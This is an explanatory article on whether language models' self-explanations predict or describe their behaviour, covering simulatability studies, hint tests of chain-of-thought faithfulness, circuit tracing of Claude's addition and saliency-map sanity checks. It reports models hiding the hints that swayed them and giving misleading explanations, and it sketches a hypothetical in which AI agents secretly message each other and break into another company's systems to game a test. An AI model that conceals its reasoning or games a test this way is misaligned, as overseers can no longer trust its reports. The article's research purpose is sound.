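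To find out, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. (The GPT-5 models are one family, for example, and the Claude 4.5 models another.) In one example, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that a saleswoman would soon leave her job. GPT-5.2's explanation put the most weight on how recently she had joined the company. Sonnet's emphasized that her salary was low and her position junior for her age and degree. The next employee had a higher degree and had been there for three to five years. GPT-5.2 predicted that she would stay, and Sonnet predicted that she would leave. All five predictors correctly guessed each model's answer about this second employee when given that model's own explanation, but guessed wrong when given the other model's.

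The average difference was much smaller than this example suggests. GPT-5 models had an NSG of 35.9% with their own explanations and 31.7% with borrowed ones. In the other four families, the advantage of a model's own explanations was between 1.7 and 3.0 percentage points. Borrowed explanations provided 88% to 95% of the benefit, so most of what helped the predictors was general reasoning about the case that any competent model could have supplied.

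Mayne and colleagues interpret the remaining advantage as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. The advantage appeared even in the Gemma models, which don't write hidden reasoning before they answer, so access to that reasoning can't fully explain it. The researchers also conclude that self-explanations contain information that can't be derived from a model's inputs and outputs, but their experiment doesn't establish this. Each of the other models had only explained its own answer, which happened to be the same, and hadn't studied the behavior of the model in question. Someone who had tested GPT-5.2 on a few hundred employees might predict its next answer better than someone relying on either explanation.

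### A principle that didn't survive a change of gender

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation "highly misleading" if all five predictors got the next answer wrong after reading it. The rate was 15% for Qwen 3 0.6B, 7.7% for GPT-5.2, and 5.8% for Gemini 3 Flash, the lowest rate they list. The definition doesn't require that the predictors would have been right without the explanation, so the explanations may not have caused all of these errors.

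The clearest example is a dilemma about a self-driving car with failed brakes. The car can continue into a barrier, killing the four men inside, or swerve, killing four women crossing on a red signal. The two groups have the same occupations. GPT-5.2 chose to continue and explained that staying on course is generally better than swerving into pedestrians. Claude Opus 4.5 made the same choice and cited a principle of not actively causing harm.

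The researchers then swapped the genders, so that the women were in the car and the men were crossing. Both models chose to swerve.

The four men die in both versions. "It spares the women" fits all four answers, and an outsider can discover this pattern with two requests and no access to internals. But the explanations would have led a reader to expect the opposite answer the second time. Chance may have played a part, since the researchers recorded only one answer to each version, though this is less likely when two models reverse in the same direction. Repeating the two questions would settle whether it did.

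Explanations were least useful for these moral dilemmas, with an average NSG of 6%, compared with 43% for diabetes. Explanations from Gemma 3 12B made predictions about the dilemmas worse, with an NSG of −30%.

An explanation can also mislead by leaving something out. Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white, never-married female executive earned more than $50,000 a year and gave her occupation as the main reason. Its explanation didn't mention race or marital status, but the model predicted the opposite for a Black, divorced executive whose other details were the same. Both details changed at once, so this pair doesn't show which one mattered.

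The income data don't suggest that models selectively hide their use of sensitive information. Changes in race, sex or age were no more likely than other changes to come with a highly misleading explanation, while changes in education and occupation were more likely to. Mayne and colleagues conclude that the models mostly had trouble describing how they used complicated factors. That seems right for the average case, but it wouldn't reassure the second executive.

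The model's reported confidence gives users a rough warning of when an explanation may be less useful. Explanations improved predictions by about 12 percentage points when reported confidence was high and by 4.5 points when it was low. Oddly, the high-confidence answers weren't more likely to be correct.

### Earlier tests, from 2023 to 2025

These results surprised people partly because earlier ones had been discouraging. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin and colleagues (2023) added biases to prompts, for example by rearranging the worked examples so that the correct option was always "(A)". Such biases lowered the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 by as much as 36%. The models' step-by-step explanations hardly ever mentioned the biases and instead gave other, plausible-sounding reasons for the wrong answers.

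The same year, Chen and colleagues ran their simulatability test, in which readers use a model's explanation to predict its answers to related questions. They asked GPT-4 whether it's hard to get a BLT in Casablanca. It answered "yes" and explained that Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people don't commonly eat pork. A reader would then expect GPT-4 to say it's also hard to find pork belly there, but when asked, it answered "no".

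On yes-or-no questions like these, about 77% of predictions based on GPT-3.5's explanations were correct, compared with 81% to 84% for GPT-4's. Chen and colleagues considered this low, since guessing would get about half right. People's ratings of how plausible each explanation was had almost no correlation (about 0.02) with how accurate the predictions were, so readers couldn't tell a useful explanation from a misleading one by how good it sounded. Training models to write explanations that people like might therefore not make the explanations more accurate.

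The study had no comparison group without explanations, so it can't show how many answers readers would have predicted correctly anyway. Mayne and colleagues added that comparison. They also object that some of the related questions tested knowledge the explanation didn't cover. In one case, a model compared the weights of a hummingbird and a pea, and the next question was whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. A reader can't predict the model's answer without knowing what weight it would assign to a dollar bill.

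Mills, Su and colleagues (2023) did include a control without explanations in *ALMANACS*, and their results were worse. They gave two small open-weight models unusual yes-or-no questions on 12 topics, such as hiring decisions and moral dilemmas. GPT-4 then predicted each model's probability of answering "yes" to new questions, using ten similar questions with the model's answers. In some runs, GPT-4 also received an explanation of each answer.

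Averaged over the topics, no type of explanation improved predictions compared with the control. Self-explanations didn't help with either model, and neither did two methods that used the models' internals, one based on attention and one on gradients.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic tested models that write a chain of thought before answering. The researchers asked questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favored one of the options. When the models switched to the hinted answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in its chain of thought only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39% of the time.

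### Why the verdicts differ

The hint tests count concealed influences, while NSG measures predictive value. The same explanation can do badly on one and well on the other.

Suppose a model bases its heart-disease predictions on chest pain, age and a note of the referring doctor's suspicion, but its explanations mention only chest pain and age. Of 100 similar patients, 95 have the same note as the original patient, and someone relying on the explanation correctly predicts the model's answer for all 95. The other five differ from the original only in the note, which reverses the model's answer, so the same person gets those five wrong. That is 95% accuracy, but a hint test based on the note would show that the explanations never mention a factor the model uses.

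Both results would be true. The explanation could help a patient who wants to know what the model would have predicted for him at a different age, but it would badly mislead a hospital that bought the model for an independent second opinion, because the model sometimes just copies the first opinion.

An explanation can also pass the hint test but give a predictor almost no useful information, as when it lists every item in the file, including the doctor's suspicion.

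Mayne and colleagues argue that hint tests are becoming uninformative because newer models rarely follow the hints. If a model ignores the hint in 98 of 100 questions, researchers have only two cases left to examine. Anthropic wrote in its documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that it had no viable dedicated evaluation of whether the model's reasoning was faithful. But a model that follows only one hint in 50 might still conceal every hint it follows.

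Mayne and colleagues acknowledge that their NSG results may not carry over to a model that is trying to hide what it's doing, since the models had no obvious reason to misreport anything in their tasks.

Mills and colleagues also measured predictive value, so the disagreement with *ALMANACS* needs a different explanation. Their models were small, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, but size alone can't be the reason, because Gemma 3 4B had the best score in the later study. Gemma is much newer, which may have helped. The *ALMANACS* test was also harder. GPT-4 had to generalize from ten explained examples to a scenario with new details, while a predictor in the heart-disease task gets the explanation for a nearly identical patient. When Mayne and colleagues allowed larger differences between the patients, explanations became less useful in their test too.

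Neither approach reveals how a model computes its answer. A model can be good at naming the factors that matter and still misdescribe its computation. For example, Claude says it adds two numbers using the schoolbook method, but it computes the sum in a different way.

### Human readers

Mayne and colleagues used only AI models as predictors. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) also tested people. The 28 participants saw a yes-or-no question with GPT-4's answer and predicted how GPT-4 would answer a follow-up question, first without its explanation and then with it.

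Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, while their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. With about 700 predictions in each condition, the improvement in accuracy amounts to around 15 extra correct answers, which could easily be due to chance. A user who becomes much more confident but hardly more accurate could be worse off than one who never asked for an explanation.

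The participants' notes show that explanations helped when they stated a rule that also applied to the follow-up question. After reading that the National School Lunch Program gives free or cheaper lunches to eligible students, a participant could work out how GPT-4 would answer a question about whether few students are guaranteed lunch. Explanations helped little when the follow-up changed a condition they didn't cover. Some explanations were persuasive but irrelevant. One participant read a comparison between mail carriers and people in more dangerous jobs, and concluded that GPT-4 would classify police work as dangerous. Hong and Roth give this as an example of how readers can abandon a correct prediction for a wrong one.

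AI predictors gained much more from the same kinds of explanation, about 15 percentage points for a stronger model and 30 for a weaker one. On the questions that people also answered, an AI predictor made the same prediction as the human only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if both guessed at random. So an NSG of 35% with AI predictors doesn't mean that a doctor or a patient would benefit as much.

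### Self-explanations against attributions

Users who want to predict a model's answers could also calculate attributions and put them into words. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) compared the two approaches. Three small open-weight models answered questions about Wikipedia passages, and GPT-5 mini predicted their answers to other questions about the same passages. The attributions came from the deletion method of Monteiro Paes and colleagues. A fixed template turned them into statements such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences", followed by those sentences.

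| Explanation given to GPT-5 mini | Gain in correct predictions (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 18 to 24 |
| Highest-scoring sentence | 10 to 17 |
| Highest-scoring sentence plus its top words | 8 to 9 |
| Self-explanation written after the answer | 3 to 4 |
| Highest-scoring word | −1 to 1 |

The plain template beat the self-explanations that models wrote after answering, which is a good result for attributions, though they take many more requests. A single word was useless, probably because it is hard to tell from "30" alone which rule the model found. Having another model rewrite the attributions in more fluent English added only about 2 points. The rewritten version presumably read better, which is one more reason not to judge explanations by their style.

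The chain of thought helped far more than the other explanations, but it may have done so partly by giving answers away. In one case, a model noted in its reasoning that the passage never mentions an Office of Eastern Medicine. The follow-up question was when that office was founded, and GPT-5 mini correctly switched from a made-up date to "no answer". A reader would learn about the passage from this reasoning, but little about the model. Chains of thought from Llama 3 also improved predictions of *other* models' answers by 18 points on average, about three quarters of the 24-point gain for Llama 3 itself. As with the borrowed explanations of GPT-5.2, most of the useful information was about the task.

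Earlier studies found no such advantage. Chains of thought and explanations written after the answer did about equally well in Chen and colleagues' experiment and in Hong and Roth's study with human participants. Both studies used general-knowledge questions with no passage to search, so the benefit may depend on having a shared text.

### Odd answers to open-ended questions

People are most likely to ask a model "Why?" when it has done something strange, but the evidence for self-explanations is weakest in those cases. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested how Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B explained their unusual behavior and mistakes in response to open-ended prompts. Five predictors, ranging from a small Gemma model to Claude Opus 4.8, did no better with the explanations than with the conversation alone. Extra training made the explanations more specific and confident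 but often wrong, so they helped the weaker predictors and misled the stronger ones.

In Mayne and colleagues' study, each patient is described by a row in a table, and each answer is a "yes" or a "no". An explanation can mention only a limited number of factors, and the important ones are probably those that any doctor would name. There's no such list of factors if the shop's chatbot suddenly offers a customer a refund and a poem. The chatbot's explanation might be right, but there's currently little reason to expect that explanation to predict what the chatbot will do next. The shop would learn more by deleting parts of the prompt and running it again.

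### Chain of thought as evidence

A model's answer depends on its chain of thought, but not on an explanation it writes afterwards. The chain of thought can still leave out other causes of the answer, as the hint tests showed.

Users of the main hosted models get at most a summary of the raw reasoning. They can ask the model to write out its steps in the answer, as Hong and Roth did with their small models, but a reasoning model will usually have done its hidden reasoning before it writes these steps. They may be closer to an explanation written afterwards than to the chain of thought that did well in the table.

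For simple predictions, users may lose less from this than they'd expect. Mayne and colleagues compared the raw reasoning of the open-weight Qwen 3 models with the short explanations in their answers, and the explanations were consistently more useful to predictors. The reasoning averaged 722 words and the explanations 135, and the models had been asked to name the important factors only in the explanations.

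Raw reasoning is more valuable to someone investigating a particular incident. Suppose a company tests the hacking abilities of a large group of AI agents, and some of them break into another company's computers. The agents were supposed to be isolated from each other, but investigators find that they had been exchanging messages.

The agents may have broken in to steal the answers to the test or to find out how its scoring software worked. The first explanation is the more obvious guess, but the break-in alone would fit either. The agents' messages and raw reasoning could show which is more likely, but ordinary users wouldn't see them.

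Models also wrote this evidence, so it could be incomplete, like the chains of thought that left out the hints. If the agents had used the messages to coordinate the break-in, the messages would be somewhat better evidence than an explanation requested afterwards, because they would have helped cause the break-in. The investigators could also test their conclusion. If the agents were trying to understand the scoring, then agents given a full description of the scoring software should be less likely to break in. The company could check this in a sealed copy of the test, without examining any activations.

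This kind of investigation may get more difficult. In September 2026, OpenAI said that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra was becoming harder to monitor. Even investigators who have the full reasoning text would then be unsure whether it contains what mattered, which is a milder version of the problem users already have with summaries.

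## How Claude adds two numbers: tracing an answer inside the model

Researchers who have a model's weights can compare its explanation of an answer with the computation that produced the answer. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model Anthropic released in October 2024, for the sum of 36 and 59, and it answered 95. When they asked how it got that, it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and then added 3, 5 and 1 to get 9.

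Inside the model, researchers found a different method, with one path for the approximate size of the answer and another for its last digit. The size path combines "something near 36" with "something near 60" and gets "near 92". The last-digit path uses a memorized table of one-digit sums, in which a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Late in the computation, the two results combine to give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

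This works because any ten consecutive whole numbers include exactly one that ends in 5. If "near 92" covers 88 to 97, then 95 is the only candidate. The estimate can be off by a few units without changing the answer, and the model doesn't have to carry a digit.

### Why the right answer fits both accounts

The schoolbook method and the two-path method, when they work properly, both give the correct sum for 36+59 and every other pair of numbers. A user could try all 10,000 sums from 0+0 to 99+99, get only correct answers, and still not know which method the model used. Only a wrong answer or evidence from inside the model could favor one method over the other.

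The model's self-explanation doesn't describe how the model got its answer, even though it is very plausible and its steps correctly show why 36+59 is 95.

Lindsey and colleagues think the mismatch comes from training. The model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but it learned to add because training adjusted its weights until the answers came out right, and nothing forced its explanation to match its method. The researchers also checked that the model used the same internal steps in the chat where they asked for an explanation as it did for the bare prompt "calc: 36+59=", so it hadn't switched to the schoolbook method.

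### Why one neuron rarely has one meaning

Interpreting a model's activations one neuron, or unit, at a time mostly fails, because a typical neuron responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons.

Suppose a layer has only two neurons. The concept "rabbit" sets them to (1, 0), "Texas" sets them to (0, 1), and "ends in 6" sets them to (1, 1). The first neuron is active for both rabbits and numbers ending in 6, so it has no single meaning. A researcher who sees (1, 1) also can't tell whether it means "ends in 6" or a rabbit in Texas.

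A sparse autoencoder resolves such cases by preferring explanations with few parts. It is a small network that researchers train to split an activation $x$ into many features, most of them inactive at any moment, and to rebuild the activation from those features. A common version of the training minimizes

$$\|x-\hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i |a_i|,$$

where $\hat{x}$ is the rebuilt activation, $a_i$ is the strength of feature $i$, and $\lambda$ sets the price of using features. If the autoencoder has a feature for each of the three concepts, "ends in 6" alone rebuilds (1, 1) at a price of $\lambda$, while "rabbit" and "Texas" together cost $2\lambda$. It therefore picks "ends in 6". That's usually the better guess, though it would be wrong for a story about a rabbit in Texas.

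People then label each feature by looking at texts in which it is active. Addition makes this unusually easy, because researchers can chart a feature's activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. But Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) report in *Circuit Tracing*, the companion paper on the method, that they made many mistakes when they labeled the addition features from ordinary text alone. For instance, they took the feature for "6 plus 9" to mean "the sum ends in 5", which would also cover 7 plus 8. They expect vaguer concepts, such as different shades of refusal, to be even harder to label correctly.

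### From features to a traced answer

A sparse autoencoder describes the activations at one point in the model, but not how the model computes the next activations from them. Ameisen and colleagues used transcoders to describe that step. Each layer of a language model has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP, which processes the information at each token. A transcoder learns to predict an MLP's output from its input, so researchers can put it in the MLP's place. Like a sparse autoencoder, it uses features that are mostly inactive.

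In the "cross-layer" version they used, a feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer's MLP and all later ones:

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

Here $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ is the predicted output of the MLP in layer $\ell$, $a^{\ell'}$ holds the strengths of the features that read from layer $\ell'$, and the matrix $W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}$ sets how much each feature contributes. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers trained a transcoder with 30 million features.

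Replacing all the MLPs with the transcoder gives a "replacement model", which approximates the original using parts that people can label. In a test on a smaller, 18-layer model, the best replacement predicted the same next token as the original about half the time. The test excluded easy cases, where the original gave one token a probability of at least 80%.

To explain one answer, the researchers therefore patch the replacement model for that prompt. They add the difference between the real activations and the predicted ones as "error nodes", which nobody can interpret, and they copy the original model's attention patterns. The patched model gives exactly the same output as the original because the researchers built it to, so the match is not evidence that the explanation is right.

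Next they draw an attribution graph, whose nodes are the active features, the input tokens, the errors and the possible outputs. The influence of a feature $s$ on a later feature $t$ is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t},$$

the strength of $s$ times the weight of the connection. If "ends in 6" has strength 2 and a weight of 0.4 to the "6 plus 9" feature, it contributes 0.8. If "ends in 9" has strength 3 and a weight of 0.3, it contributes 0.9, and together they supply 1.7 of the input that activates "6 plus 9". (These numbers are invented.)

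The graph also shows why the model needs something like a lookup table. A feature becomes active when the total $f$ of its weighted inputs is high enough. Suppose one feature tried to detect "the sum is 5" straight from the two digits. Because its inputs simply add up,

$$f(1,4) + f(2,3) = f(1,3) + f(2,4).$$

If the feature is active for 1+4 and 2+3, it must also be active for 1+3 or 2+4, neither of which adds up to 5. So the model needs a step in between, where features respond to particular pairs of digits.

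A full graph can have millions of connections even for a short prompt. Software cuts the number of nodes to about a tenth, losing about 20% of the behavior explained, and people then group similar features by hand. The simple picture of two paths is the result of this pruning and grouping.

### Changing a feature and watching the answer

The graph describes the patched replacement, so the researchers test its predictions on Claude itself. They change the strength of a group of features while Claude is working and see what happens to the output.

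When Ameisen and colleagues reversed the "ends in 6" features, the whole last-digit path weakened, but the size path stayed mostly intact. The model confidently answered 98, as if it had added final digits of 9 and 9. Reversing the "ends in 9" features produced 91, although 6 plus 6 would suggest 92, and the researchers warn against reading too much into the exact digits. When they reversed the features for rough size instead, the last-digit path was unaffected.

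The answer 98 doesn't by itself rule out the schoolbook method, because carrying the 1 from 9 plus 9 also gives 98. The better evidence is that the researchers could disturb either path without disturbing the other, whereas in the schoolbook method the tens digit depends on the carry. A sharper test would be to insert features for two digits that don't produce a carry, such as 1 plus 1. The schoolbook method would then give 82, and the two-path method would give 92.

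The "6 plus 9" feature is also active when Claude completes some academic citations. The journal *Polymer* began in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced "6 plus 9" with "9 plus 9", Claude's answer changed from 1995 to 1998. This makes it more likely that the feature does what its label describes.

### How much the method leaves out

Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they present those successes in the paper. Even for those prompts, they say they captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The transcoder they trained to imitate Haiku's MLPs had a normalized reconstruction error of 21.7%, where 0% would be a perfect copy.

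The method sometimes misses the part of the computation that matters most. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude a request for malware written in scrambled letters, Claude refused, but the nodes for the scrambled words were nearly all error nodes, so nobody could trace why. The method also takes the attention patterns as given. When Claude was asked when the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B, the graph showed that it answered "B" because a feature marked B as the correct option, but not how it had recognized 1945 as correct.

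The replacement model can also reach the same result through different steps. The researchers favor cross-layer transcoders partly because they shorten the explanations. In one comparison, the average path from input to output had 2.3 steps, compared with 3.7 for ordinary transcoders. In another example, the ordinary version showed a chain of seven features about Copenhagen, which the cross-layer version collapsed into a single layer. If the original model uses the long chain, the shorter explanation is easier to read but less faithful.

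Understanding one of these graphs also takes a few hours of human effort, according to Anthropic, even for prompts of only tens of words. Lindsey and colleagues report one to two hours for the overall picture, plus time for follow-up experiments. A current model's reasoning text can run to thousands of words, so nobody could explain a customer's ordinary conversation this way on request.

These limits are a much bigger problem for using the method to explain outputs in general than for the finding about 36+59. Addition is close to the best case because the prompts are short, the right answer is known and researchers can chart the features completely. The two-path account is probably right in outline. Ameisen and colleagues found the same structure in their 18-layer model, and they note that Nikankin and colleagues had independently found language models adding numbers with a collection of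 rough rules.

### What the model can put into words

Researchers outside Anthropic have since used the tracing method. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the internals of models, hosts replications and extensions by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI and other groups. Goodfire, an interpretability company, has also replicated the method on a simple mechanism.

In July 2026, Anthropic published work on which of its internal representations a model can report, a question more closely related to Claude's wrong explanation. *A global workspace in language models*, a summary for general readers, compares models to people, who can describe a plan they're making but not how their brain adjusts their posture. The full paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduces the Jacobian lens, a tool that lists the words an activation makes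 the model more likely to output, immediately or later.

To build the lens, the researchers measure how a small change to the activation $h_{\ell,t}$, at layer $\ell$ and token $t$, would affect the last layer at that token and later ones. They average this over many positions in 1,000 texts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right], \quad t' \ge t$$

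Multiplying an activation by $J_\ell$ converts it into the format of the last layer, and the model's final step then turns it into scores for words. The averaging is meant to identify what the model is generally ready to put into words, rather than what it happens to output in one text.

The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.5 the expression (4 + 17) × 2 + 7. The number 21 came to the top of the list in earlier layers, followed by 42 and finally the answer, 49, in later layers. Neither 21 nor 42 appeared in the output. Further experiments showed that the layers where these numbers appeared were the ones that mattered for computing them.

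If Opus 4.5 described its method as "21, then 42, then 49", it would therefore be right, but the same description could still be wrong about how it added 4 and 17. A self-explanation can list the steps of a calculation faithfully and still misdescribe how the model carried out one of them.

Another experiment shows how a model can use information without having it ready to report. Claude had to continue passages whose lines broke at a fixed width. It broke its lines in about the right place, but no numbers for the line length appeared in the lens. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers did appear, and Claude answered "46". Replacing the lens's representation of the forties with that of the sixties changed this answer to "65" but didn't affect where Claude broke its lines.

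Something similar may happen with 36+59. The model may use "near 92" and "ends in 5" in a form it can't easily report, and when asked how it got the answer, it may describe the method taught in school instead. The July paper doesn't establish this. Its lens can identify only concepts that correspond to a single token, which "ends in 5" doesn't. Replacing small number words also changed the model's answers less reliably than replacing countries, and the researchers can't tell whether the model handles small numbers outside the reportable part or represents them in a way the lens misses.

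The reportable part is also small, accounting for less than 10% of the variation in activations, though it has a large effect on some kinds of reasoning. The researchers tested 50 questions with an unstated middle step, such as "spider" when the question is how many legs the animal that spins webs has. Replacing that step in Opus 4.5 changed the answer as intended 70% of the time. Replacing "spider" with "ant", for instance, changes the answer to 6. But the researchers can't yet predict which new tasks will depend on this part of the model, and they can't make sense of some of the lens's word lists.

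### Who can look inside a hosted model

Nobody can use these methods through an ordinary API. Anthropic can use them on Claude, and users see what Anthropic chooses to publish.

Anyone can use these methods on a suitable open-weight model. A free tool called *circuit-tracer* draws attribution graphs and lets people change features, if someone has already trained transcoders for the model. The Jacobian lens needs less preparation because it uses one matrix per layer and no trained features. Neuronpedia has lens results for open models, and *J-Space*, an explainer on Hugging Face, reproduces a small example.

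Users can reasonably form a guess about a hosted model from an open one, but they still have to check it against the hosted model's outputs, as with the stand-ins for GPT-4o.

### Which sums would come out wrong

The internal explanation doesn't predict an error for 36+59 itself. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the "6 plus 9" features, Claude's answers spread over a range of about five numbers, so the size path was precise enough to pick out a single number ending in 5.

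If the size path got some other sum wrong, the answer would probably have the right last digit and be off by 10. Forgetting a carry in the schoolbook method can also put the answer off by 10, but that answer is always too low, and the error can only happen in sums that have a carry.

| Sum | Right answer | If the size estimate misses | If a carry gets lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36+59 | 95 | 85 or 105 | 85 |
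| 42+36 | 78 | 68 or 88 | no carry to lose |

So the accounts differ most on sums without a carry, like 42+36. Someone who believed Claude's explanation would trust these most, because each column can be added separately, but someone who knew about the two paths would have no reason to trust them more than sums with a carry. An answer of 88 for 42+36, or of 105 for 36+59, would be hard to explain as a lost carry.

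The difference should grow with longer numbers, if the model handles them the same way. An estimate of 92 for a true sum of 95 is off by about 3%. For 2,436 + 3,159 = 5,595, a 3% error is about 170, and more than 30 numbers within 170 of the right answer end in 5. If the internal explanation holds, the model's answers would then have a correct last digit, roughly the right size and mistakes in the middle digits. With the schoolbook method, mistakes would be no more likely in the middle columns than elsewhere, apart from the carries. But the researchers traced only the addition of two-digit numbers, so both predictions go beyond their evidence, and a model could well have extra paths for longer numbers.

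A user can test all this without access to the model's internals by sending it a few thousand sums, half with carries and half without, and sorting the wrong answers by the size and direction of the error. She would use the internal evidence mainly to decide which errors to look for. If the model never made a mistake, she'd learn nothing about its method, but she also wouldn't need an explanation to predict its answers.

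She would have to make sure the model answered immediately. If it first wrote out the sum column by column, as a reasoning model might in its hidden text, it could use each written step for the next. Its errors could then follow the schoolbook pattern even if it still added each pair of digits from a memorized table.

The most surprising prediction from the internal explanation is that a model that had learned "6 plus 9" badly might also give the wrong year when citing volume 36 of *Polymer*. The explanation "carried the 1" would not lead a user who found a mistake in a sum to check the years in a bibliography.

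## Heat maps from a scrambled network: when explanations from inside the model mislead

Tracing one of Claude's answers through its features takes hours of human effort. Gradient attribution also uses a model's internals, but it runs automatically and gives every part of the input a score. For images, researchers usually display the scores as a heat map (or "saliency map") in which the pixels with the highest scores are brightest.

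A gradient measures how fast the output changes as one input number changes. The computer calculates it by working backward from the output through the network's weights and activations. Someone without access to the internals could estimate it by changing one pixel slightly and sending the image again, but a gray image of 100 by 100 pixels would take 10,000 requests, one for each pixel, and the service would have to return precise scores. Text is harder because nobody can change a word slightly. Gradient methods for text work on the lists of numbers that represent each token inside the model, and users of a hosted model can't send those.

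### Dividing an output of 6 between two inputs

Suppose a model multiplies two numbers, $f = x_1 \times x_2$. For the input (2, 3), the output is 6 and the gradient is (3, 2). So a small increase in $x_1$ raises the output by three times the size of that increase, and a small increase in $x_2$ raises it by twice the size of that increase.

This is correct, but it doesn't show how much of the 6 came from each number. The gradients add up to 5. Multiplying each gradient by its input gives 6 and 6, which add up to 12.

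A gradient can also miss an important input. If a credit score rises with time at an address for the first 12 months and then stays flat, the gradient for that input is zero for an applicant with 24 months, although she would have scored much lower if she had just moved in.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed a method called integrated gradients to solve this. It starts from a baseline input $x'$, such as a black image, and moves in a straight line to the actual input $x$. Each score is the average gradient along the way, multiplied by the total change in that input:

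$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

With a baseline of zero, the line in the example runs through the points $(2\alpha, 3\alpha)$. The gradient for $x_1$ is $3\alpha$, which averages 1.5, and $x_1$ changes by 2, so its score is 3. The gradient for $x_2$ is $2\alpha$, which averages 1, and $x_2$ changes by 3, so its score is also 3. The scores add up to 6, because integrated gradients always add up to the difference between the output and the baseline's output.

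But the scores are less useful for predicting how the output changes. They're equal, yet adding 1 to $x_1$ raises the output by 3, while adding 1 to $x_2$ raises it by only 2. Setting either number to zero lowers the output by 6. The impossibility theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues covers integrated gradients, among other methods. The scores also depend on the baseline, and changing it from zero to (1, 1) makes them 2 and 3.

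Sundararajan and colleagues couldn't find an experiment that reliably distinguished a bad attribution method from a badly behaved model, so they defended their method with axioms instead. Other researchers later found counterexamples to their claims that only this method satisfied the axioms. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gives four sets of conditions that, within a class of methods, only this method satisfies.

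One of the original axioms limits what the method can explain. It requires two networks with the same output for every possible input to get the same scores, however differently they work inside. If one network added numbers by carrying digits and another used two paths like Claude's, and their outputs always matched, integrated gradients would give them the same scores. The method needs the internals to calculate its scores, but the scores describe only the relation between input and output.

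### Replacing the weights with random numbers

If a heat map shows what a network has learned, destroying that learning should change the map. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this on Inception v3, a network that classifies photos. They replaced its trained weights with random ones in 17 stages, starting with the layers nearest the output, and compared the heat map at each stage with the original. They ran the same test on smaller networks that classify images of clothes and handwritten digits.

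The maps from plain gradients changed, and so did those from GradCAM, which uses gradients at a late layer to highlight whole regions. But the maps from guided backpropagation stayed the same, even after the researchers scrambled the entire network. This method works like plain gradients except that it discards negative values on the way back through the network, which makes the pictures look cleaner. Guided GradCAM, which combines guided backpropagation with GradCAM, also failed the test.

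Even when a network has been fully scrambled and can't recognize a bird, guided backpropagation produces a convincing picture of the bird the network appears to have recognized. Adebayo and colleagues got strikingly similar pictures from an edge detector, a standard tool that finds sharp changes in brightness without using a model.

With integrated gradients, the bird remained visible after several stages of scrambling, and the ranking of pixels by the size of their scores stayed similar. But the signs of the scores, which show whether a pixel counted for or against the answer, changed so much that the correlation between the old and new signed scores fell to about zero almost immediately.

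This happens because the method multiplies by the input. For example, if a model adds up weighted pixels and the baseline is black (0), each pixel's score is its value times its weight. In an image with two black pixels and two white ones (1), the white pixels might have trained weights of 0.4 and −0.1 and random weights of −0.3 and 0.2. Both of their scores change sign, but the black pixels score zero with either set of weights, so a heat map that ignores signs highlights the white pixels both times.

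In a second test, the researchers shuffled the labels of the training images and trained new networks until they had memorized more than 95% of the wrong labels. These networks did no better than guessing on new images, but guided backpropagation still highlighted most of the digit. If a heat map for a CT scan looked the same after the network was trained on randomly assigned diagnoses, it couldn't explain the connection between the scan and the diagnosis.

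*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) repeated the scrambling test and found that every method that left the gradients unmodified was sensitive to it.

### Whether the test is fair

Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that a method can fail a sanity check because of the images used. A standard picture of a handwritten digit contains only the digit. A random network may also respond mostly to the digit, in which case highlighting it is correct for both the trained and the random network, and the similar heat maps don't show a flaw in the method.

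Yona and Greenfeld therefore designed tasks in which the right heat map should differ between the trained network and the random one. In one task, each image combined two photos, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted just the espresso for the trained network and both photos for the random one. In another, a network learned to tell whether the bottom half of a digit was missing, and its heat maps for complete digits clearly differed from a random network's. Guided backpropagation and plain gradients both passed these tests, so Yona and Greenfeld see no reason in the results to prefer either method.

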